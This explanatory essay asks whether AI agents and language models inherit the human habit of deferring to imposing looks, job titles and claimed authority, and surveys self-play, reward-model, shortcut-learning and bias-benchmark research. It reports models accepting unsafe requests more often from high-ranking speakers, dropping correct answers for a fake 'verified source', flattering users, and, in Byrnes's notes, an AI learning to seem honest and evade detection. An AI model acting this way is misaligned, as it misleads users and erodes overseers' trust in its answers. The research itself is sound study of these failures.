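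Agents that train together can still be vulnerable to a powerful partner. Li and Dennis warn in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* that when cooperative agents train only to do well at a shared task, power can become so concentrated that one agent's failure or malice would ruin the results for all of them. This is probably because, if a partner is reliable throughout training, the others can't learn what happens when it isn't.

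*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports more recent evidence from a game in which two players build armies on a grid and try to capture each other's base, called the general. Players can see only their own cells and those next to them. An AI agent began with random behaviour and learned by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate and no reward except for winning or losing. It then beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

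The researchers looked for signs that the agent tracked the hidden general. Its neural network has 56 attention heads, components that give some parts of the input more weight than others, which is the engineering sense of "attention". They divided the board into 64 patches and checked where one head put the most weight in 2,048 games:

| Stage of the game | On the general's patch | Within one patch of it |
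|---|---|---|
| Before the players meet | 3% of turns | 23% |
| After they meet, with the general still hidden | 32% | 79% |
| After the agent has seen the general | 94% | 99% |
| Random guess | 1.6% | 12% |

The middle stage is the most informative. Once the agent has seen the general, the network's input includes a record of the general's location, so the 94% shows little more than that the head uses this record. Before then, the agent has to infer the location from other evidence. In one game, the head's focus narrowed as time passed without an attack, possibly because an opponent based nearby would already have attacked.

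This is good evidence that an agent can learn through self-play to keep track of the most important fact about an opponent. Straka and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show the agent relies on this head to choose its moves. They could test that by disrupting the head and seeing whether the agent's attacks got worse. They also selected this head because it put more weight on the general's patch than any of the other 55 did, and most heads had no clear interpretation. The designers also helped the network by giving it a running history of the opponent's total army and land.

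With only one opponent, the agent never has to decide whom to watch. The game also has a free-for-all version, in which a scoreboard shows the size of every player's army, but the largest army may be too far away to attack. An agent trained on that version would have to learn whether to watch the biggest opponent or the one best placed to capture its general. Straka and colleagues' simulator supports this version, but they left training agents on it to future work.

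## Whether a disembodied learner would drop, keep or rebuild the heuristic

The agent that learned Generals.io by playing against itself had no human games to copy, so it had no human habits to lose. A language model picks up many such habits from its training text, which contains many scenes in which people step aside for big men and answer the director before the technician. Whether these habits affect its decisions depends partly on how well size and job title indicate power where the model works, and partly on whether training corrects them.

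### How much weight appearance deserves

An ideal reasoner would give a person's appearance only as much weight as it deserves as evidence of their power. Suppose that power and imposingness both follow a bell curve, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they correlate at 0.5. If the agent knows nothing else about someone, its best estimate of their power is half their imposingness, which means giving the cue a weight of 0.5.

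Now suppose the agent also has a direct but imperfect measurement of power, such as a permission record. Let *r* be the correlation between imposingness and power, and *v* the variance of the measurement's errors. If those errors are unrelated to how imposing people look, Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising an estimate in light of evidence, gives:

estimated power = [*rv*/(1 − *r*² + *v*)] × imposingness + [(1 − *r*²)/(1 − *r*² + *v*)] × measured power

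The term 1 − *r*² is the variance in power that remains once the agent knows how imposing someone is. The larger this variance is compared with *v*, the more the agent should rely on the measurement.

Suppose the guard has an imposingness of 2 and a measured power of −1, while the administrator has an imposingness of −1 and a measured power of 2. The estimates are then:

| Evidence | Weight on imposingness | Weight on measurement | Guard's estimated power | Administrator's estimated power |
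|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance only | 0.50 | – | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Appearance and a poor record (*v* = 1) | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Appearance and a good record (*v* = 0.1) | 0.06 | 0.88 | −0.76 | 1.71 |

The errors in the poor record vary as much as power does, but the administrator still ranks ahead. With the good record, appearance hardly matters.

If the cue's correlation with power is only 0.05, it is nearly worthless. Its best weight is 0.05 even with no other evidence, and it accounts for only 0.25% of the variation in power. A correlation this low may be closer to the truth in a data centre, where height has little to do with access to servers. The best reason to expect an AI agent to drop the cue is that it can often look up an account's permissions in a fraction of a second, whereas early humans had few ways to measure a stranger's fighting ability without fighting him.

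But the formula describes a reasoner that knows *r* and *v*. A trained model may have learned its estimate of *r* from human stories. If titles correlate with power at 0.5 in its training text but at 0.05 in the setting where it works, it will give them ten times the weight they should get until something corrects the estimate.

### What imitation and human ratings pass on

Fine-tuning on chosen examples may not provide that correction. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes this kind of fine-tuning as imitation. Training raises the probability of each next piece of text that the expert wrote. The model learns what the expert did, but not why it was good or what to do in situations unlike the examples. If the examples show an assistant answering a director before a terse technician, the expert who wrote them may have known that this director controlled the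 budget, but the examples give the model only the title and the order of the replies.

Human ratings can also pass on the heuristic. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) warns that systematic errors in people's judgments become part of the reward model, and that language models trained with it can reproduce or amplify those errors. If raters prefer answers that treat a professor's opinion as decisive, training will reward the language model for deferring to professors.

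Reward models also have their own leanings, because developers usually build them from language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They recorded how each model scored possible one-word answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love".

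The Llama group also ranked words about authority higher than the Gemma group did. But it did so whether the prompt was about the greatest thing or the worst thing, so the difference may be in how readily authority comes up rather than how much the models favour it.

To see how long such leanings last, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data. In a run with about 77,000 human comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed, then stabilised about a third of the way through. Removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models from another group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserved features of the original language model. None of this data was meant to remove the leanings, so a smaller set of examples aimed at them might work better.

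Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, looked for the origin of 32 human-like biases, such as choosing differently when the same facts are worded differently. They took two language models with different bias patterns and fine-tuned each on the other's examples. If the examples caused the biases, the models should have swapped patterns. Models with the same pre-training had more similar patterns than models with the same fine-tuning examples, and a comparison of two other language models supported this.

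Fine-tuning still strongly affected how the biases appeared. One measure of whether beliefs distort logical reasoning, on a scale from −1 to 1, was close to 0 in both models before fine-tuning. After each model's original fine-tuning, it was 0.50 in one and −0.32 in the other. Itzhak and colleagues think that pre-training creates hidden tendencies that fine-tuning brings out or modifies. A language model that shows no deference to titles before fine-tuning could therefore show some afterwards, even if the fine-tuning examples contained little of it.

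### How a shortcut survives training

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature more exactly, as one that provides information about the answer beyond what a core feature provides in training, but not after deployment. Shortcut learning means relying on the spurious feature. If permissions are the core feature, a job title is spurious only if it adds no information beyond them in the agent's new surroundings. It may add a lot in a company where directors can overrule administrators.

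A network may rely on an account's title simply because the title is easier to learn than the account's actual power. Suppose there are two groups of servers and each account has rights on only one of them. An account can stop the job only if it has rights on the group where the job is running. The network must combine those two facts to work out whether an account can stop the job, but a grand title alone usually gives the right answer.

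LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a small neural network with the same choice. The correct answer depends only on whether two inputs differ, but a third input usually agrees with it. They prove that the network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. Its success with the shortcut then slows its learning of the true rule.

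If exceptions are rare enough, the network ends up almost always right when the shortcut works and almost always wrong when it doesn't, even with about as much data as it would need to learn the rule if there were no shortcut. When exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the rule but keeps the shortcut, with separate parts of the network handling each. Large language models are far more complicated, but the result gives a reason to doubt that learning about permissions would automatically erase a habit of trusting titles.

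*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) offers a similar explanation for language models that learn to refuse harmful requests. In training, a model can often recognise such requests from their format or from certain words. Once these cues give it a nearly perfect training score, it makes too few errors to learn much about harmful intent. This can happen in imitation learning and in reinforcement learning with a simple right-or-wrong reward. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) treats a hint that a famous professor favours one answer as a shortcut of this kind, because it lets a model skip the reasoning it would have used to reach its own answer.

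Reinforcement learning corrects a habit only if the habit affects the reward. In one common form, the model tries the same task several times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored above average. Suppose the agent answers the "Supreme Director" before the administrator in 90% of attempts. If the order doesn't affect the reward, training doesn't push the agent toward either order. If answering the administrator first earns a reward of 1 and answering the Director first earns 0, the average is 0.1. The administrator-first attempts score 0.9 above average and the others 0.1 below, so the habit should weaken.

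Experiments in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) suggest that reinforcement learning leaves much of a model's earlier behaviour unchanged. Reinforcement learning made a language model better at mathematics, science questions and using software tools, while its scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning produced similar improvements but much larger losses on the unrelated tests.

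Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to where the answers come from. Reinforcement learning makes some of the model's own answers more likely and others less likely, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards answers it would rarely have given. The study measured lost abilities, not lost biases, but the same mechanism should preserve biases too. A habit of deferring to titles could therefore survive long training on programming tasks where titles don't matter.

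Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found a further obstacle in reinforcement learning where software checks the answers. They first trained networks on images in which some classes were much rarer than others, then used reinforcement learning. The more uneven the classes were in the first stage, the longer the networks took to learn the rare ones in the second. In language models, reinforcement learning left the internal representations largely unchanged, and training on a mixture of problems mainly improved performance on the easy ones.

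Training on hard problems changed the representations and extended what the models could do, but too much of it made them worse at easy problems. If cases where a dull account outranks a grand one resemble the rare classes, adding a few of them to ordinary training may achieve little. Training the agent only on such cases for a long time might teach it to ignore titles even where they are useful.

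A shortcut can also survive training when its errors lower the reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 for answering the account that matters most. In training, titles identify that account 95% of the time. Checking permissions always identifies it, but the time this takes reduces the reward by 0.1. Relying on titles then earns 0.95 on average and checking earns 0.90, so training favours relying on titles. If the agent moves to a company where titles are right only 60% of the time, relying on them earns 0.60 on average, while checking would still earn 0.90. Developers could prevent this by making checks faster or by choosing training tasks in which titles are right less than 90% of the time.

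### New shortcuts for finding power

An agent that ignores titles still can't investigate everyone. Suppose 1,000 accounts can post in its channel and 10 of them can stop its job. Checking everything one account can do takes 1 unit of work, so checking them all would take 1,000. If 20 accounts have an administrator badge, including 9 of the 10 that can stop the job, the agent can find those 9 by checking only those 20, which takes 20 units of work. If knowing each person's plans is worth 4 units, as it was for the administrator, the agent gains 36. Finding the tenth might take another 980 units for a gain of 4, so the agent shouldn't search for it.

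The badge would then play the part that size plays for people. Other cues could do the same, and each would produce its own mistakes:

| Cue | Why it often indicates power | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | They determine which commands an account can give | They miss a manager who can give the administrator orders, and thieves can steal passwords |
| Budget | Whoever pays for the servers can stop paying | The money may already belong to another project |
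| Computing resources | An agent with many servers can do more and may crowd others out | A weak agent can rent servers for an hour to look important |
| Reputation | It summarises what many others have experienced | Fake accounts can praise one another, and old successes may no longer matter |

These cues are likely to track power over an AI agent's work better than height does, but their reliability depends on how much harder they are to produce for someone without that power. If 180 impostors could give themselves a badge without effort, the agent would have to check 200 accounts to find the same 9 people, and the search would no longer be worthwhile. Restarting a test server on request shows that an account can restart that server, whereas a badge next to its name may show only that someone edited a profile.

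Limited attention can also hide an agent's mistakes from it. If it never looks at accounts without badges, it gathers little evidence about how often they matter, and its confidence in the badge may grow because it sees no exceptions. Checking a few accounts at random would lower its immediate gain but might reveal a manager who has power without a badge. The agent would also need to notice when a cue stopped working, since an organisation can change its permission system suddenly.

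### When looking powerful gives someone power

People yield to imposing individuals, which gives those individuals real power. The argument for dropping the heuristic has so far treated imposingness only as evidence of power. Suppose the administrator stops the job only in response to noise complaints, and does so for 30% of complaints from the tall, loud guard but 5% of complaints from a small, quiet one. If the job is worth 100, a complaint from the first guard lowers its expected value by 30, and one from the second lowers it by 5. Neither guard has a login, so the difference of 25 comes entirely from how the administrator reacts to them.

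Better permission records would not reveal this. The formula assumed that measurement errors were unrelated to appearance, but records that leave out informal influence will understate the power of imposing people in particular. Suppose total power is the sum of formal and informal power, which are uncorrelated and measured on the same standard scale. If imposingness correlates at 0.5 with informal power and not at all with formal power, its best weight stays at 0.50 even when the agent has perfect records of formal power. To reduce that weight, the agent would need evidence about influence itself, such as how often the administrator had given in to each guard before.

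Whether the guard keeps this influence depends on who makes the decisions. If software replaced the administrator and considered only the measured noise level, the guard's height would stop mattering. But if that software had learned from people to give way to commanding language, the "Supreme Director" would have power over it. Even agents that had never learned this habit would then have an instrumental reason to pay attention to the title, much as a convention can make it sensible for a smaller animal to yield.

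An AI that predicts people well must therefore represent the cue, even if it gives the cue no weight in its own judgments. To predict that the administrator will probably ignore the quiet guard but might obey the loud one, it has to represent how the guards differ and how she responds to that difference. It can do this without judging that the loud guard's complaint is better founded. If it forgot the heuristic, it would predict her behavior less accurately.

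The same representation could still make the habit easier to acquire. Nguyen and colleagues argue that language models tend to rely on features they already have when they are trained on a new task with reinforcement learning. If a model already represents how commanding each speaker sounds because it needs this to write dialogue, it could use that feature to decide whose request to answer first. A feature for tracing permissions through several systems might take much longer to develop.

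### Choosing an AI's social drives

Designers would have more direct control over an AI with innate drives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes considers what reward function programmers should write for an AI that learned as the human brain does. Byrnes wants to start from human social instincts without copying all of them.

Byrnes would keep two drives, based on the circuit behind the employee's reactions to Zoe. Sympathy Reward would make the AI care how its friends feel, and Approval Reward would make it want their approval and eventually take pride in its own conduct. Byrnes would leave out the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering and the urge to provoke enemies, perhaps by keeping the setting that separates friends from enemies always positive. Byrnes also thinks a drive to make others afraid lies behind the human pursuit of dominance,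 and sees no use for it in an AI.

This design does not require an innate reaction to tall people. Programmers could even choose whose approval the AI wanted, using software that recognises particular people on video. In the machine room, they could make it value the administrator's approval and not the guard's, regardless of either person's size. That preference would come from the programmers, not from an inherited habit or the AI's own conclusion about who could affect its work.

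Leaving out a drive could make an AI worse at reading people. In Byrnes's account, people read others' feelings through their own. An AI that did the same but lacked a major emotion might misread people who had it. Byrnes suggests that designers might have to include even spite, at a very low level or only during training, unless they found another way to represent it. An AI without any fear of large, angry men might similarly underestimate how frightened the administrator was.

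A desire for approval can also create a new shortcut. Byrnes expects an AI to learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because the impression it makes immediately affects how people react. It might then flatter the people whose approval it had learned to want. Byrnes therefore hopes to give the AI a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding, which might develop into pride in telling people the truth even when they disagreed. An AI with that pride would have less reason to give in to a powerful person who was wrong.

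*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* also asks whether good conduct would last if nobody had enough power to catch or shame the AI. People may follow norms partly because they could get caught, and a very capable AI might find ways to avoid almost any chance of that. Byrnes thinks pride in one's own honesty could survive this imbalance of power, but only with the right design.

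Besides the drives written into its code, the AI would learn reactions from experience, and Byrnes sees a dilemma in how it would do so. Suppose some system labels situations as good or bad, and the AI's gut reactions are trained on those labels. If the training continues, the AI will eventually meet new situations in which the labels no longer match what its designers intended. If the training stops, the world and the AI's understanding of it will keep changing until the old reactions no longer mean what they once did.

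An agent that learned to be alert around people who stopped its jobs would face the same choice. If it kept learning, the "Supreme Director" could post a stern message just before every scheduled restart until the agent reacted to the name alone. If it stopped learning, it might stay alert to the old administrator for years after she had left and hardly notice the script that replaced her. Byrnes tentatively favours continued learning, partly because human values already change in this way, and hopes that an AI with foresight would protect the values that mattered to it. The notes describe these ideas as new and in need of scrutiny, and Byrnes treats the kind of AI they concern as hypothetical.

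### Which systems would do what

A chat assistant that learns mainly from human examples and ratings is the most likely to keep the heuristic. It seldom finds out whether a user who claimed to be a director was one, and its raters may use the heuristic themselves. An agent that manages servers gets better feedback. If its training includes many cases where titles and permissions disagree, checking is quick, and it loses work when it makes mistakes, it has good reason to give titles little weight. It will probably still use badges and budgets as cues, because it can't trace everyone's influence.

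A system that learns only from its own experience has no human habit to keep, but it can develop new shortcuts. The agents in the Chicken experiments, for example, learned whom to yield to from identity numbers. If such a system later worked among people, it might discover that commanding voices got results and start paying attention to them for that reason.

Training might teach many language-model agents to consult permission records while leaving their older response to titles intact, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's network. The older response would then matter most when the records were missing or the agent had little time. Falling back on titles would not always be a mistake, because an ideal reasoner with no other evidence and a correlation of 0.5 would also give them a weight of 0.50.

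## How current models respond to imposing faces, titles and claims of authority

In the experiments closest to the machine-room scenario, a model sees pictures of people or receives messages from people with titles. Whether its response is a mistake depends on the cue. A model may be reasoning well when it gives some weight to a doctor's title, since the title is a reason to believe a medical claim, but a person's height is no reason to believe what they say about a server.

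### Which faces look dominant

Psychologists often explain first impressions of faces with the valence-dominance model, which Oosterhof and Todorov proposed in 2008. In this model, people's many judgments of a face mostly come down to how trustworthy or warm the person seems (valence) and how powerful or assertive they seem (dominance). Dominance is close to imposingness, as far as a face can convey it.

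In *Replicating Human Social Perception in Generative AI*, Gürkan, Njoki and Suchow (2025) tested whether multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, show the same pattern. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro photographs of 60 men and 60 women. The models rated each face from 1 to 7 on 13 traits, following the instructions that an international project had given to people in 11 world regions.

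The researchers then used principal component analysis, which combines many ratings into a few scores that account for most of the differences between faces. A trait's loading is its correlation with one of these combined scores. In the human pattern, trustworthiness loads strongly on the first score and dominance on the second, with little overlap:

| Who rated the faces | Trustworthiness on first score | Trustworthiness on second score | Dominance on first score | Dominance on second score |
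|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2008 study) | 0.94 | −0.06 | −0.24 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.87 | −0.18 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.81 | −0.34 | 0.39 | 0.85 |

All three models passed the project's test, which required the expected loadings to be above 0.7 and the others below 0.5. But the test uses only two of the 13 traits. When Gürkan and colleagues compared the loadings of all 13, the models' first score closely matched the human one in every region, with a similarity of 0.97 or 0.98 out of 1. The similarity for the second score was 0.65 to 0.79, which the researchers classed as "not similar" in every region. The models' ratings therefore seem to resemble people's in which traits go with looking trustworthy, but less so in which go with looking dominant. Although the three models' loadings differ, the paper gives almost identical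 similarities for all of them, so the figures may contain a mistake.

The table also shows that dominant faces scored slightly higher on the first, favourable dimension in all three models but slightly lower in the 2008 study, perhaps because people found them a little threatening.

These photographs and human ratings of them had been available to researchers since 2015, so the models may have learned something about them in training. Even a perfect match with the human ratings would show only that a model can reproduce people's opinions about who looks dominant. Sell and colleagues' results suggest that those opinions are only a rough guide to strength, and they don't indicate who can stop a job.

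### Muscles, height, clothes and weapons

*VIGNETTE* (Raj, Wei and colleagues, 2025) included height and muscularity among more than 160 descriptions of people. The researchers joined AI-generated pictures of individuals in pairs and asked three open models (LLaVA 1.6, Llama 3.2 Vision and DeepSeek-VL2) which of the two people was, for example, competent, honest or dominant. The models tended to link height with competence. Muscular people scored high on agency, a group of traits that includes confidence, ambition and dominance, and low on morality. In the study of police cadets, by contrast, muscularity had no detectable effect on how honest or law-abiding a man seemed to people.

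The height result is better evidence that models associate the word "tall" with competence than that they respond to a tall body. The pictures for these questions were portraits, and the researchers generated each person separately, so a "tall" man did not necessarily look taller than the man beside him. The answer options also identified the people by description, so the models could have responded to the word instead of the picture. When Raj and colleagues replaced the descriptions with "left" and "right" in a related task, the models' choices changed greatly or even reversed for several kinds of people.

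*StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026) had tighter control over what changed between pictures. The researchers generated 500 faces and made about 50 versions of each, changing one feature at a time, such as a hairstyle, a tattoo or clothes. Six open models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, then chose between pairs of descriptions such as "wealthy" and "poor". The researchers asked each model every question 12 times per picture, varying the order of the wording, and measured how often it chose the more favourable description.

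Across all 25 questions, business clothes raised that share by 8.5 percentage points for young people and 16.3 points for elderly people. Streetwear lowered it by 6.7 points for young people. Worn-out clothes lowered it by more than business clothes raised it. The clothing pictures showed the whole body while the originals showed only the head and shoulders, so some of these differences may come from the framing.

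Appearance had the most effect on judgments of style and wealth. Averaged over all the changes, the share of "stylish" answers rose by about 24 percentage points and the share of "wealthy" answers by about 11, while answers about honesty, loyalty and trustworthiness hardly moved. Clothes are some evidence of wealth, so a model that uses them to guess who is rich isn't necessarily making a mistake. They are worse evidence of competence, and they don't show who has access to a system.

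Kolli and colleagues also found that the models judged obese people less favourably. But they classed bodies only as thin, normal or obese, with no muscular category, and included no questions about who was strong, dominant or dangerous. Their study therefore provides evidence about status but little about formidability.

The most direct evidence on physical threat comes from fantasy characters. *Kiss up, Kick down* (2024) had GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku rate how aggressive 5,185 computer-generated characters looked, on a scale from 1 to 7, and compared their ratings with those of ten people. With the other listed features held constant, the ratings changed by these amounts:

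| Feature | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Haiku | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | +1.65 | +1.16 | +1.00 |
| Visible teeth | +2.11 | +1.21 | +1.51 |
| Covered face | +1.54 | +1.04 | +0.95 |
| Black clothes | +0.97 | +0.54 | +0.79 |
| White clothes | −1.10 | −1.05 | −0.47 |
| Smile | −1.53 | −1.43 | −1.39 |

Every feature moved the models' ratings in the same direction as people's. A weapon is real evidence that someone can do harm, but black clothes are mostly a convention of stories and films. A model that had learned only which people can injure others would be unlikely to add half a point or more to its rating for black clothes. The ratings therefore fit the view that models learned what looks threatening from human sources, including the shortcuts people use.

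### Describing people's prejudices and acting on them

Many experiments on appearance don't separate a model's knowledge of human prejudice from its own priorities. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) instructs the model to estimate how people in society might judge others by appearance, even if those judgments reflect stereotypes. It then shows the model two edited versions of one photograph and asks which person it would feel more comfortable approaching for directions. A model that picks the face most people would pick is following its instructions, so its answer shows what it has learned about human prejudice but not how it would treat either person.

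Two newer benchmarks come closer to testing decisions. *CSR-Bench* (2026) has separate questions about traits, such as trustworthiness, and about actions, such as whom to hire or how risky someone is. Appearance is the only evidence in the pictures, so the benchmark tests whether a model declines to judge. *FairLens* (2026) uses hiring, legal and healthcare scenarios to test whether models infer, for example, a person's threat level or professional role from their face.

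A model's descriptions of people don't reliably predict which people it will choose. Raj and colleagues asked their models whom to select for various roles. The models chose handsome and attractive people more often, despite giving them low scores for competence. They described college students favourably but seldom selected them. A high rating for dominance therefore doesn't establish that a model would hire that person, obey them or answer their message first.

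Raj and colleagues repeated the selection task with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and again found uneven choices, but the models' preferences differed. For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash disagreed about handsome people. This check used only 100 pairs of pictures, all of people cooking, so most descriptions can only have appeared a few times.

None of these visual experiments gave the person in the picture any power over the model's task. They also didn't measure whether the model looked for more information about imposing people or took precautions against them.

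### Rank in simulated conversations

Verbal cues are more relevant to most AI agents, which interact with people mainly through text. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had models play both sides of conversations between people of unequal rank, such as a school principal and a teacher or a head chef and a sous-chef. The first speaker tried to change the other's mind in one experiment and made a request that a model should refuse in another. GPT-5 judged the outcomes, and in a check it agreed with human annotators about four times out of five.

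The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the first speaker succeeded:

| Model | Persuasion, low rank | Persuasion, high rank | Unsafe request, low rank | Unsafe request, high rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 26.6 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0 | 30.9 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 18.3 | 24.7 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9 | 18.5 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5 | 23.2 | 6.1 | 9.8 |
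| GPT-5 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 5.2 | 7.4 |

Higher rank helped slightly in every case. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it produced about one extra success in every 17 attempts at persuasion. The advantage was generally smaller in larger models of the same family. For persuasion, it fell from 6.1 percentage points to 1.6 in Llama and from 4.7 to 1.8 in Qwen, but only from 4.1 to 3.3 in Mistral. GPT-4.1 showed the largest advantage for unsafe requests, so size isn't the whole explanation. The figures also vary between experiments. The small Qwen model's advantage for persuasion was 4.7 points in the comparison of sizes but 5.9 in the main results.

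Rank was sometimes evidence of who was right, because the topics matched the speakers' occupations and a principal may know more than a teacher about the matter in dispute. A principal can also affect a teacher's career, so the teacher has a practical reason to go along. Neither reason makes an unsafe request acceptable, so the gap for those requests is harder to defend.

The result is also hard to interpret because the models were playing characters. GPT-4.1 also had its high-ranking characters say "we" more and "I" less than their subordinates, as researchers have observed in human groups. A model that writes hierarchies this well may have the teacher give in because teachers often do. The result would then describe human deference well, but it would not be evidence that the model itself would defer to a principal.

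Vijjini and colleagues also told the models not to let rank influence the outcome. GPT-5's characters then gave in to persuasion only 1.6% of the time for low-ranking speakers and 1.8% for high-ranking ones, so the instruction nearly eliminated persuasion along with the gap. In Llama 3.1 8B, the instruction lowered both rates, but high-ranking speakers were still about 30% more successful than low-ranking ones, as they had been without it. The researchers wanted to remove the influence of rank while keeping that of good arguments, and the instruction did not clearly achieve this in either model.

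Not all models prefer high rank, either. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), models played a professor answering requests for articles, datasets or CVs from people in 112 countries. The academic status they favoured differed substantially between models. In Barkett's experiment, which set status against capability, two different models largely ignored the ranks the researchers had assigned them.

### A verified source and a confident user

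Claims of expertise have much larger effects than rank did in those conversations. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models mathematical, legal and medical problems, each with an answer endorsed by someone at one of four levels of expertise. When the endorsement was wrong, the models followed it more often as the endorser's expertise increased, and they also became more confident in the wrong answer.

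*Authority Bias in Language Models* tested eight models on trivia questions, adding a note that said a verified source gave a particular wrong answer. In seven of the models, the note changed between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. In the five open models, a tentative suggestion changed the fewest answers and the "verified source" wording changed the most.

In a separate comparison, the wrong answer came either from the verified source or from a user who claimed to be a domain expert. The table gives the resulting change in the rate of wrong answers, in percentage points:

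| Model | Verified source | User claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

The other three models responded more evenly to the two cues. In Qwen3.5, for example, the user's effect was 85% as large as the source's. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model that neither cue misled, although the researchers could interpret only about 77% of its answers, compared with over 90% for the others.

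The two notes differed in tone, since the user was only "pretty sure". To check whether tone explained the gap, the researchers quoted the same claim each time and changed only the description of the speaker. The gap between source and user was still 20 points in Qwen3.5, 34 in OLMo 3.1 and 50 in GPT-OSS. Developers increasingly train models not to agree with users' mistakes, which may explain why an expert user had almost no influence on Grok 4.20 or GPT-5.4.

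Some of the models' trust in the verified source could be reasonable. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model is 90% sure of the first, but a source that is right 95% of the time gives the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the source is right on this question is (0.1 × 0.95)/(0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 68%, so the model should change its answer. If the source is right only 80% of the time, the probability is about 31% and the model should keep its answer. To judge how much of the deference is irrational, we therefore need to know not only how often the model changed its answer, but also how sure it was and how reliable it had reason to think the source was.

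In the experiment, the only evidence of verification was the word "verified", which anyone can type. The note resembles the "Supreme Director" account, whose title anyone can adopt. A model's trust in the note should depend on who added it and how they checked the answer. The model might trust the same words in the output of a database that its developers maintain, but doubt them in a stranger's message.

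*Authority Bias in Language Models* cites work by Wang and colleagues in which a statement of expertise had little effect by itself, while wrong opinions had more influence when phrased in the first person than in the third. This fits poorly with the idea that models simply defer to whoever has the best credentials.

### Impressions of the person writing

Users often reveal something about themselves without stating a title. *Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) studied whether models form impressions of users' warmth and competence, the two main dimensions in a widely used psychological theory of stereotypes. Two small Llama models and OLMo 2 7B each wrote about 275,000 messages from imaginary users with specified traits, such as "friendly and meticulous".

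When a message was followed by the question "What is your impression of me?", the models nearly always gave flattering answers, so their answers matched the intended traits little better than chance. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained here on the models' internal activity, predicted warmth correctly about 80% to 90% of the time and competence about 75% to 85% of the time. Asking a model what it thinks of a user is therefore a poor way to find out what it represents about that user.

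These impressions also predicted how the models behaved in 2,000 real conversations. Users whose messages scored higher for warmth and competence got answers that a larger model rated as better, and users who seemed less competent got more hedging. The researchers accounted for message and answer length, but not for question difficulty. A clear, polite message may be easier to answer well, so the result doesn't prove that the impression caused the better answer.

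A message with an imposing tone would tend to score high for competence but low for warmth. The list of traits counts "dominating" as a sign of high competence, and one message Llama wrote for a "double-faced, dominating" user demands immediate and perfect responses because the user is paying. Warmth was the stronger predictor of a good answer in all three models. If a demanding tone raised the competence score as much as it lowered the warmth score, the "Supreme Director" could therefore expect slightly worse answers than someone equally competent and more polite.

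In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes also gave tweets in African American Language lower competence scores than tweets in mainstream white American English, and the gap remained when paired texts had the same content. Dialect is not evidence of competence, so this looks like a human prejudice that the model learned from its training text.

*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) compared answers to users whose profiles suggested high or low status. High-status users got answers that were more positive, by 0.48 standard deviations, and that another model judged more helpful, by 0.26. If the scores follow bell curves, then in a random pair of one high-status and one low-status user, the high-status user would get the more positive answer about 63% of the time and the more helpful one about 57% of the time. The advice to high-status users also referred more to networks. A person's position can justify different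 advice, since an executive may have contacts that a cleaner lacks, but the cleaner should still get equally helpful answers.

### How much of this did models learn from people?

Models' responses to appearance are the clearest sign of human influence. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) argues that models interpret pictures through the language people have used to describe them, so models pick up any bias in the captions. A model seems to gain nothing in its own work from associating black clothes with aggression, so learning from human descriptions is the simpler explanation. But most of this evidence comes from questions about how people look, so it shows that models have learned human judgments without showing that they use them to decide whom to pay attention to.

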